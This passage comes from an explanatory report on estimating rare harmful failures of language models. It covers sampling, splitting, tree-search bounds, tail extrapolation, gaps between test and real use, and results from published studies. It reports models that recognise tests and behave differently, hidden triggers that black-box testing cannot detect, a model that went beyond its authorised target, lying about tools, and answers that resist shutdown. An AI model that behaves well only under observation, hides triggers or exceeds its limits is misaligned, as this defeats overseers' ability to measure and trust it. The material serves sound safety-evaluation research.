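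Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a search can fail completely. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code from which nobody can feasibly work out the input. A search would not find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model with a secret trigger for bad behaviour could be similarly hard to search. Extrapolation might help there, but these experiments did not test that.

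### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting measures a rare event as a chain of more likely ones. Suppose testers can score how close each trial comes to a failure. They set a series of rising thresholds, the last of which is the failure itself. The probability of failure is then the product

P(pass level 1) × P(pass level 2 | passed level 1) × … × P(failure | passed the level before).

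Twenty steps with a probability of one half each give a total probability of about one in a million. The testers can estimate it as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 candidates at random and score them.
2. Set the threshold at the middle score and discard the half below it.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 candidates again.
4. Make small random changes to the copies and reject any change that takes a copy below the threshold. The changes must follow rules that otherwise preserve the original distribution.
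5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the failure, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

In the ideal case, where the candidates at each level are independent, each share has a relative standard error of about 3%, and the error grows to about 14% over 20 steps. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million trials for the same precision, while splitting uses about 20,000 candidates plus the model runs needed for the random changes.

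Splitting works only if the score gives some warning of a failure. If the conversation leading to a harmful answer looks as harmless as any other, the procedure may discard it in an early round and miss that route to harm, just as importance sampling can.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to language models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using Wu and Hilton's models and rare tokens. Text is hard to change in small steps, so their method changes the model's internal activations. It fits a distribution to activations recorded on ordinary inputs and scores each candidate set of activations by how far the rare token is from being the model's first choice. Splitting continues until the rare token is the first choice.

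Parulekar and Liu also propose a new way to score the estimates. In the rarest cases, importance sampling often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite at zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. The new measure stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than overestimating it.

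The choice of error measure can change which method looks best. Under Wu and Hilton's measure, an estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, while one ten times too high has an error of 1.4. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both mistakes about equally, splitting beat the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation did best because its estimates tended to be too high. An estimator that tends to overestimate risk is safer for supporting a claim that risk is low, even if its typical error is larger.

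Parulekar and Liu say that their method does not certify safety. The distribution they fit to the activations may be wrong in the rare region that matters, and some of the activations that splitting reaches may not correspond to any possible text. Even the true probabilities are uncertain at the low end, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in four billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for whole harmful replies from a large model.

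### Searching the tree of answers

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree. Each possible first token is a branch from the root, each possible second token is a branch from the first, and so on until the answer ends. The model gives a probability for every branch, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of that answer. A program can therefore explore the tree and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds, without drawing any samples.

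Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on a prompt's failure probability. Their program searches a tree of possible answers, exploring the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm. They assume that a harmful partial answer stays harmful however it continues, so once the judge labels one as harmful, the program counts the probability of all its continuations. A poor choice of branches makes the bound less useful but still valid, because unexplored branches can only add to the total. Unlike a 95% confidence bound, it has no 5% chance of being wrong, provided the judge's labels are correct. In three of their four experiments, the judge only looked for certain words, so a hit did not always mean that the answer was dangerous.

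The lower bounds can be extremely small. In one experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, the program generated 1,000 tokens and proved that the failure probability was at least one in 750,000. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens produced no harmful answer, giving an exact 95% interval from 0% to 10%. Together, the two results leave an upper limit about 75,000 times the lower one.

A lower bound on the failure probability can prove that a risk is present, but a claim that the risk is low needs an upper bound. For example, a lower bound of one in 750,000 is consistent with a failure probability of one in 100,000 or one in 20. Even a lower bound of zero doesn't show that the risk is low, because the search may have missed the inputs that cause failures.

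Lower bounds come close to the true value when a few likely answers account for most of the failures. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) use this in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* to measure how often models reproduce text from their training data, allowing for a few changed tokens. Their program keeps about 20 of the most likely partial answers at each step, extends them and adds up the probabilities of the final answers that closely match the original text.

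In one test on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the search proved that Llama 2 7B would reproduce the passage almost exactly about 1% of the time. This was 89% of the value estimated from 10,000 random samples, and the search took only about as much computation as 20 samples. Reliable sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage when the probability is 0.1%. When small differences were allowed, the share of Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. Memorised text suits this approach because the model gives it a high probability at nearly every step. But harmful advice can take countless forms, each with a tiny probability, so a search may find only a small part of it.

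Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) calculate both kinds of bound with a program called *BEAVER*. It tracks the total probability of the answers it has found to be harmful, of those it has found to be harmless, and of those it has not yet resolved. If these totals are 0.5%, 70% and 29.5%, the failure probability is between 0.5%, if none of the unresolved answers are harmful, and 30%, if all of them are.

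*BEAVER* always extends the most likely unfinished answer. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of extending answers can resolve all those above a chosen probability in fewer model steps. They tested five models on 300 prompts that combined requests to continue offensive text with instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. Answers were at most 32 tokens long, and a classifier judged whether they were toxic. The table gives the average bounds on the probability of a toxic answer and the number of prompts for which *BEAVER* could prove that this probability was above 10% or at most 10%.

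| Model | Average bounds | Proved above 10% | Proved at most 10% | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9% to 32% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B | 21% to 43% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% to 100% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68% to 97% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% to 98% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

On this task, *BEAVER* proved 7.6 times as many prompts to be above 10% as a program that sampled answers at random. But the sampling program also had to work without any chance of error. It added up the exact probabilities of the different answers it had seen, so a repeated answer added nothing to the total.

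An ordinary confidence bound compares better with *BEAVER*'s bound when the aim is to show that the risk is low. For Qwen3-30B, *BEAVER* used an average of 579 model steps per prompt, enough to write 18 complete answers. If all 18 were harmless, the exact 95% upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer would be 15%. *BEAVER* left 22% of the probability unresolved on average, so its upper bound would typically be higher for a prompt where it found no harmful answers. However, its bound doesn't have the confidence bound's 5% chance of being wrong.

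Longer answers make the search much harder. If a model gives its top token a 90% probability at every step, its most likely 32-token answer has a probability of about 3%. For a 300-token answer, it is about two in 100 trillion. Nearly all the probability then stays unresolved, so the upper bound stays close to 100%. With ordinary sampling, the upper bound depends on the number of answers, not their length, so the company would still need about 300,000 harmless answers to show that a prompt's failure probability is below one in 100,000.

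## Can a small test forecast failures at a much larger scale of use?

A small test can sometimes forecast failures at a larger scale if testers measure each prompt's failure probability instead of recording whether one answer failed. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 answers and one that fails once in a billion will both almost certainly pass a single trial, although the first is a million times as risky. Testers can estimate the highest failure probability in a much larger sample from how quickly the probabilities rise among the riskiest prompts in a small one.

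### Why a few prompts dominate

The company's assistant could fail in one conversation in 100,000 even if no typical prompt is risky. Suppose that 9,999 of every 10,000 prompts have a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a failure, and the remaining one has a 10% chance. In a million conversations, the ordinary prompts would cause 0.1 failures on average and the 100 risky ones would cause ten. The risky prompts would therefore cause 99% of the failures, but a test of 400 prompts would have only a 4% chance of including any of them.

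Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk for *n* prompts with failure probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. The table shows each measure for 100,000 conversations with this assistant.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest of the *n* failure probabilities | 10% |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold | One in 10,000, for a threshold of 1% |
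| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ) | 64% |

Worst-query risk matters most when users can repeat or share a prompt. Behaviour frequency shows how often people will come across risky prompts. Aggregate risk matters when a single failure would be catastrophic, and it can be high even if each prompt's risk is low. For example, if a million prompts are each sent once and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

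### Extending a line

All three measures depend on the upper tail of the distribution, which a small test barely reaches. Jones and colleagues estimate the rest of the tail by extrapolation:

1. Estimate the failure probability *p* of each of *m* test prompts, drawn from the same distribution as the *n* prompts in real use.
2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of *m* scores counts as a one in *m* + 1 event, the second highest as two in *m* + 1, and so on.
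4. Plot the logarithm of these shares against the scores and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

The score has no upper limit, but it always converts back to a probability below 100%, however far the line goes.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 prompts and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The tenth-highest failure probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000, which correspond to scores of −2.63 and −2.22. Prompts that are ten times rarer therefore score about 0.41 higher, and extending the line gives these forecasts:

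| Prompts in use | Forecast highest score | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

No prompt in the test fails more than once in 10,000 answers, but the forecast for a million conversations includes a prompt that fails about once in 15 answers. The forecast also implies one or two failures in total. More than half of that total would come from the riskiest 0.1% of prompts, and the test contained only about one such prompt.

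The forecast is very sensitive to the slope. If the ten probabilities had risen from one in a million to one in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 18% instead of 1.7%.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest of many random draws. One of its main theorems states that if the distribution of the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable shape as the number of draws grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the share of draws above *ψ* is

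1 − exp(−e^(−(*ψ* − *μ*)/*β*)),

where *μ* sets the location of the curve and *β* its spread. For high scores this is very close to e^(−(*ψ* − *μ*)/*β*), whose logarithm is (*μ* − *ψ*)/*β*, a straight line.

Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel family by analogy with training. When developers train a language model with more computation, its average prediction error falls roughly in a straight line if both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Searching more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar pattern. The analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't prove it, so the method's value depends on how well it forecasts.

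### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained as assistants. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others from the same set.

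The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The 28% of forecasts outside the factor of ten must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 to produce an average that high.

A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did worse, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The table shows the average logarithmic errors as the factor by which a typical forecast was wrong.

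| Measure | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 times | 235 times |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk | 19 times | 330 times |

These experiments mostly measured stand-ins for harmfulness. For worst-query risk and aggregate risk, the stand-in was the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful information. A program can calculate this probability without sampling any answers, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information. For behaviour frequency, the stand-in was the probability of one important word, given that the model had already written the start of the sentence. The results therefore show that the tail of these stand-ins is fairly predictable, but the tail of real harmful answers may have a different shape.

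In a smaller experiment that came closer to real failures, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the answers that contained the important word. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when the highest probability in the test was used as the forecast, without extrapolation. This task was easier because the large set had at most 100 times as many prompts as the small one and sampling could detect only fairly high probabilities.

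Jones and colleagues also tested whether a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) could lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting a shutdown. For single questions, the line's forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. When they combined each system prompt's results over ten questions, the line was no better, with an average error of seven points compared with six for the bell curve. A model's choice between two written options may also be a poor guide to what it would do in an open-ended task.

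Angell and colleagues avoid fixed sentences by estimating the probability of any answer that a judge labels harmful, using the importance sampling described earlier. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of test prompts with a failure probability of at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds *τ* is

1 − *F*(*τ*)ⁿ.

For example, if 0.1% of prompts exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds it is 63%. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded harmful requests to estimate *F* and found that the formula predicted the results for the other 70% well.

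That is an easier test than forecasting for new users. Each request had 25 rewordings, which were split at random, so nearly every request in the larger group also had a rewording in the smaller one. The formula also doesn't extrapolate beyond the highest probability in the test. If no test prompt exceeds *τ*, *F*(*τ*) is 1 and the forecast risk is zero for any number of new prompts.

### More attempts at the same prompts

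Another kind of forecast covers more attempts at the same prompts. If a prompt fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *N* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Estimating *p* as the observed failure rate in 100 answers would treat any prompt with no observed failures as perfectly safe. A prompt that fails on average once in 500 answers has an 82% chance of passing all 100 attempts, but an 86% chance of failing at least once in 1,000.

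*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* addresses this by fitting a beta distribution, with parameters *a* and *b* as before, to the failure probabilities of all the prompts together. The expected share of prompts with no failure in *N* attempts is then B(*a*, *b* + *N*)/B(*a*, *b*), which for large *N* shrinks in proportion to *N*⁻ᵃ. If testers have observed the share with at least one failure after *n* attempts, they can forecast

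share after *N* attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − share after *n* attempts) × (*n*/*N*)ᵃ.

Suppose 60% of prompts have failed at least once after 100 attempts and the fitted *a* is 0.3. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80%. A small *a* means many prompts have failure probabilities close to zero, so the share that have failed rises slowly.

The paper tested this on 159 harmful requests, with two models, two judges and three ways of varying the attempts. It used 100 attempts per request to forecast the share of requests with at least one failure in 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple formula. For a fixed total number of attempts, the estimate of *a* was most precise at about ten attempts per prompt, provided enough different prompts were available.

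The beta distribution fitted acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. In the others, the fit was borderline or too many requests had failure rates near zero or 100%, which suggests two groups of requests instead of one continuous spread. The basic model also implies that every request will eventually fail. A version that allows some requests never to fail can correct this, but a limited number of attempts cannot show whether a request never fails or fails very rarely.

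Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also recommend a beta distribution and explain why simply extending a line through the observed shares can go wrong. The points on the line come from the same answers, so they are not independent, and some are much less certain than others. A pattern that hardly shows in the first few attempts can also take over later. Suppose the share of prompts with no failure after *k* attempts is

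0.95/*k* + 0.05/*k*^0.1.

After ten attempts, 13.5% of prompts have had no failure. On logarithmic axes, a line through the values for one and ten attempts predicts that 0.24% will still have no failure after 1,000 attempts, but the true share is 2.6%. The line overstates the risk here because it doesn't account for a small group of unusually safe prompts.

Both methods assume that each attempt is independent and has a fixed failure probability. Kazdan and colleagues therefore exclude users who learn from earlier answers and change their approach. The fitted curve also describes only the kinds of prompt in the test.

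Broadwater's repeated-sampling test needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it also covers only the prompts sampled. Its estimates stabilised after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt, and more answers to the same 90 prompts would give no information about other prompts.

### When the line fits and the forecast fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the straight-line method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

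In one example, Schwarzer and Niekum used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts for the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude), although the second set was only about eight times as large as the first. They chose this example because its error was large, but it shows that a forecast can fail badly even without a long extrapolation.

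They trace the errors to three causes, including chance variation in the highest test scores. Treating the highest of *m* scores as exactly a one in *m* + 1 event also tends to make forecasts from ten points too high, which may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. More test prompts help because they reach further into the tail. The ten highest scores cover the top 10% of the distribution with 100 prompts and the top 1% with 1,000. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the average error of Jones and colleagues' worst-query forecasts by a factor of almost five.

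Another cause of error is a tail that curves. The tail of a bell curve falls faster than a straight line on this plot, so extending the line makes the forecasts too high. If the tail falls more slowly, the forecasts are too low. A curve too slight to see in ten points may still cause a large error after a hundredfold extrapolation.

The most dangerous cause is a group of rare prompts that behave differently from the rest. Suppose the company's 1,000 test prompts fit the line in the worked example perfectly, but one prompt in 20,000 belongs to a group that causes failures half the time. There is a 95% chance that the test contains no prompts from this group. In a million conversations, about 50 prompts from the group would cause about 25 failures, while the line predicts one or two. The worst-query risk would be at least 50%, compared with a forecast of 6.5%.

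The company could not detect the error from the test results, even if it measured the 1,000 failure probabilities more precisely. It would have to test about 60,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including even one from the group. Extrapolation can therefore forecast rare failures on the kinds of prompt in the test, but it can't replace a sample large enough to include the other kinds.

Schwarzer and Niekum give an example in which one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompts, while ten billion prompts in use would contain about 100. Forecasting from that test to that level of use would mean extrapolating by a factor of 10,000. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated worst-query risk by more than a factor of 900, so their accuracy figures don't cover such a forecast.

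Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger set that represents real use, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the average squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk did. However, the method cannot learn from kinds of prompts that are missing from both the small test and the training set.

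Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release. The company could measure failure probabilities on a sample of real prompts, refit the line as the sample grows, and check whether new prompts fall where the line predicted. A prompt far above the line would show that the forecast had missed something, possibly before that prompt had produced any harmful answers. The new sample would also reflect what customers actually ask, whereas forecasts made before release all assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real use.

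## What if real use differs from the test?

An upper confidence bound on the failure rate applies only to the distribution that the testers sampled. Suppose the company's assistant fails in every conversation in Welsh and in no others. If one test conversation in 100,000 is in Welsh, the assistant has a 99.6% chance of completing 400 test conversations without a failure. The resulting bound of 0.75% is correct, because the failure rate on the test distribution is only 0.001%. But if a council in Wales adopts the assistant and 90% of residents' conversations with it are in Welsh, it will fail in 90% of them.

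In Kaur's general form of this counterexample, all the failures lie in a set of inputs that almost never appear in the test but nearly always appear in real use. Without an assumption that links the two distributions, a clean test puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Running more tests of the same kind is inefficient. The company would need about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of including any Welsh, whereas one deliberate test in Welsh would reveal the problem.

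### When the size of the difference is known

If testers know how the two distributions differ, they can correct for it by reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. Suppose 5% of the company's test conversations were about medicine, but 25% of real ones will be. Each medical conversation then gets a weight of 25%/5%, or 5, and every other conversation gets a weight of 75%/95%, or about 0.8. If the only failures in 400 test conversations were two medical ones, the failure rate would be 0.5% in the test but an estimated 2.5% in use.

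Reweighting also weakens a clean result. The company's 400 conversations included only 20 about medicine, and 20 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%. In the worst case all the failures are medical, so the upper bound for real use is 25% of 13.9%, or about 3.5%, instead of 0.75%. Multiplying the ordinary bound by the largest weight is quicker and gives 3.7%. Both calculations assume that medical conversations in the test resemble real ones. Neither gives a useful bound if real use contains many inputs of a kind that the test left out, because their weight is infinite.

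Sometimes testers can limit only the overall size of the difference. A common measure is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. If this distance is at most *τ*, then

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in the test + *τ*.

In the worst case, every conversation that is new in real use ends in a failure, so the distance between the test and real use is added to the bound. With a distance of 5%, the company's bound rises from 0.75% to 5.75%. The rule is nearly useless for rare failures, since claiming a failure rate of at most one in 100,000 would require a distance smaller than one in 100,000.

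Kaur compared two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The paper scored similarity in two ways, by the words in the prompts and by a neural network's representation of whole sentences. The test prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. The two test sets were also about as different from each other as from the real queries, so combining them would not bring a test much closer to real use.

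LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly records ordinary requests, so prompts written to provoke harm should look different from it. Those prompts might still be close to what real attackers send, so this comparison does not show that the test sets are unlike hostile use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets. A difference in wording also does not show how much the failure rate differs, or in which direction.

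### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns the counterexample into a theorem about how wrong any estimate must be. The theorem concerns a model that behaves differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and it rests on these assumptions:

- Triggers make up at most a share *ε* of the test distribution and at least a share *δ* of the deployment distribution.
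- On all other inputs, the unsafe model's answers are indistinguishable from a safe model's. On triggers, the two models never give the same answer.
- The testers see only inputs and outputs. They draw *m* independent inputs from the test distribution and have no sample of real use.

Let *L* be the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method the testers use to estimate the risk in use, its expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

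(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)ᵐ.

The proof considers a test that contains no triggers, which happens with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ᵐ. The testers then see the same results from either model. But the two models' risks in use differ by at least *δL*, so any estimate is off by at least *δL*/2 for one of them. Averaging over the two models gives an error of at least *δL*/4. This constant is cautious, because the two errors always add up to at least *δL*, so their average is at least *δL*/2.

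Suppose triggers make up 0.1% of the company's test distribution and 10% of real use, and that the unsafe model fails on every trigger and only on triggers. It would pass a test of 400 conversations 67% of the time, yet cause 100,000 failures a day in a million daily conversations. By the theorem, the error is at least 0.1/4 × 0.67, or 1.7 percentage points. The testers would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of meeting a trigger.

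A longer test therefore helps, but testers who find a trigger still don't know how common triggers are in real use. In the theorem, they only have to decide between two models whose risks they already know. A real company that saw one failure in 1,000 tests would not know whether to expect failures in 0.1% or 10% of real conversations.

An adaptive tester, who chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers, might do better. For this case Srivastava scatters the triggers over all possible inputs with a random hash function, so that every new input has the same probability *ε* of being a trigger however cleverly the tester chooses it. The error is then at least

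(*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*).

This bound contains *ε* instead of *δ* because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in the test. The table compares the two bounds for the company's example.

| Trials | Minimum error, fixed test | Minimum error, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.7 percentage points | 0.015 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 percentage points | none |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percentage points | none |

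The adaptive result is much weaker, and it does not show whether a skilled tester could find a trigger that is common in real use. A tester could think of either of Srivastava's example triggers, which are toxic language and, for a self-driving car, snow.

Srivastava produces a large gap between test and use against adaptive testers only by using cryptography. The trigger is a pair of matching numbers. Whoever supplies the inputs in real use has the secret needed to make such pairs, but the testers don't. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the testers then can't distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one with any feasible amount of testing, even if every input in use is a trigger. This describes deliberate sabotage better than an accident of training. The result also fails if the testers can run the calculation that links the two numbers, because they could then make matching pairs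 themselves.

In Srivastava's last result, testers can examine the model's internals with a probe that recognises triggers imperfectly. They also have a sample of real use, which was unavailable in the earlier theorems, so the probe may not be the only reason the result appears to offer a way out. With a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, estimating the risk to within one percentage point at 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million inputs from real use and as many from the test distribution. If the company could label real conversations directly, it would need about 18,400 of them under a standard bound of the same type.

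The proof also contains an error in its correction for the probe's mistakes, which leaves out how often the probe raises a flag. If 10% of inputs are triggers and the model fails on exactly those, the published formula gives a risk of 1.2% instead of 10%. The sample of real use is the useful part of the result.

### Testing for several groups of users at once

A company may know its groups of users but want one test that covers them all. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when this is possible. They call each distribution of inputs an environment and ask how many trials it takes to estimate the failure rate in each of *k* environments to within a margin *h*.

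If the environments have nothing in common, the number of trials grows in proportion to *k*/*h*², which is no better than testing each one separately. If they overlap, the testers can draw one sample from a blend and reweight it for each environment. The number of trials is then proportional to

(1 + *V*) · log(*k*/*α*)/*h*²,

where *α* is the permitted chance of error. *V* measures how badly the environments overlap. To find 1 + *V*, the testers calculate the average squared weight for each environment, take the largest, and choose the blend that makes it as small as possible.

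Suppose the company has 20 groups of customers who ask about the same topics in different proportions. If no kind of conversation is more than twice as common in any group as in the blend, 1 + *V* is at most 2. The shared sample then has to be about twice as large as a sample for one group with the same permitted error, instead of 20 times as large. A clean test allows an even simpler bound, because no group's failure rate can exceed twice the rate in the blend. After 400 clean conversations from the blend, the company could say with 95% confidence that every group's rate is below 1.5%.

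Wu and colleagues prove that the dependence on *V* is unavoidable for a broad class of methods, and that some growth with the logarithm of *k* is unavoidable for all of them. They also extend the method to infinitely many environments, provided each is within a small total variation distance of one on a finite list. All of this assumes the testers know the environments exactly. The general formula also requires a lot of testing when failures are rare, since a margin of one in 1,000 makes 1/*h*² equal to a million.

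Claims about every possible input are far harder to support than claims about averages. Wu and colleagues consider a program that fails only on a hidden block of consecutive inputs. If there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs and the block contains 1,001 of them, no method with fewer than about 275 million queries can reliably tell this program from a perfect one. Even a simple program can have failures this hard to find, because checking whether an input lies in the block takes only two comparisons. Some restrictions on the program make testing easier. For example, if testers know that any wrong version must fail on half of all inputs, a few random tests are enough.

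### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a case of the same problem. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its failures are triggered by inputs that look like real use, which tests may almost never include. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued on these grounds that tests which tempt a model to misbehave can reveal misalignment but cannot provide robust evidence against it.

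How serious this is depends on how often models recognise tests, and estimates of that vary enormously with the measure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its real ChatGPT conversations. The first row of the table comes from separate copies of GPT-5.2 that judged whether each transcript was a test. The other rows come from programs that read the model's reasoning.

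| Sign of awareness | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | at least 98.9% | 5.4% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is being evaluated | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.02% |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it ("metagaming") | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

Suppose the company's assistant never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognised 26.8% of the 400 conversations, the clean result would still put an upper limit of about 1.0% on its failure rate in unrecognised conversations. If it recognised 98.9%, the limit would be 68%. The 68% limit is probably too pessimistic, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not act on it. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the 1.0% limit may be too optimistic.

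Measurements of newer models have the same difficulty. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, with little change in how the model reasoned about tests.

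Testers can make a test look more like real use. To test models for sabotage at AISI, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, by copying its tools and the pattern of its requests. They built the imitation on Petri, an open-source program in which one model plays the users and tools that another model deals with. On ordinary programming tasks, the best of the models they asked to distinguish the imitation from real use was right only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models under test were also less likely to mention being tested than they were in the original Petri.

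The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios because the tasks themselves were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness caused by an unrealistic environment from awareness caused by the task. Making the environment more realistic can reduce the first kind. The second kind is less of a problem if the same task would also arouse suspicion in real use, since the model would then behave the same way there as in the test.

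There is less evidence on how the measured failure rate changes when a test becomes more realistic. Souly and colleagues could not measure this change because they confirmed no sabotage. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. Anthropic decided that its results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of extreme scenarios were not worth publishing in full. In the explanation quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that the model had often recognised the scenarios, which were all variants of three stories, and that it did not trust the model's behaviour there to be representative.

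A perfect score is hard to interpret when a model may have recognised the test. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may respect limits better, or it may be better at noticing this kind of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and advises reading the result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

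### Replaying real conversations

One way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from it. Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation:

1. Draw conversations at random from the recent use of an older model, and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use an automated judge to measure how common each known kind is.
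4. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The replayed conversations looked much more like real use than ordinary tests did. On all three measures of awareness, GPT-5.2's rates in replay were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real conversations.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release, but before anyone on the team had seen the results. The table gives six of the forecasts, with rates per 100,000 replies.

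| Misbehaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
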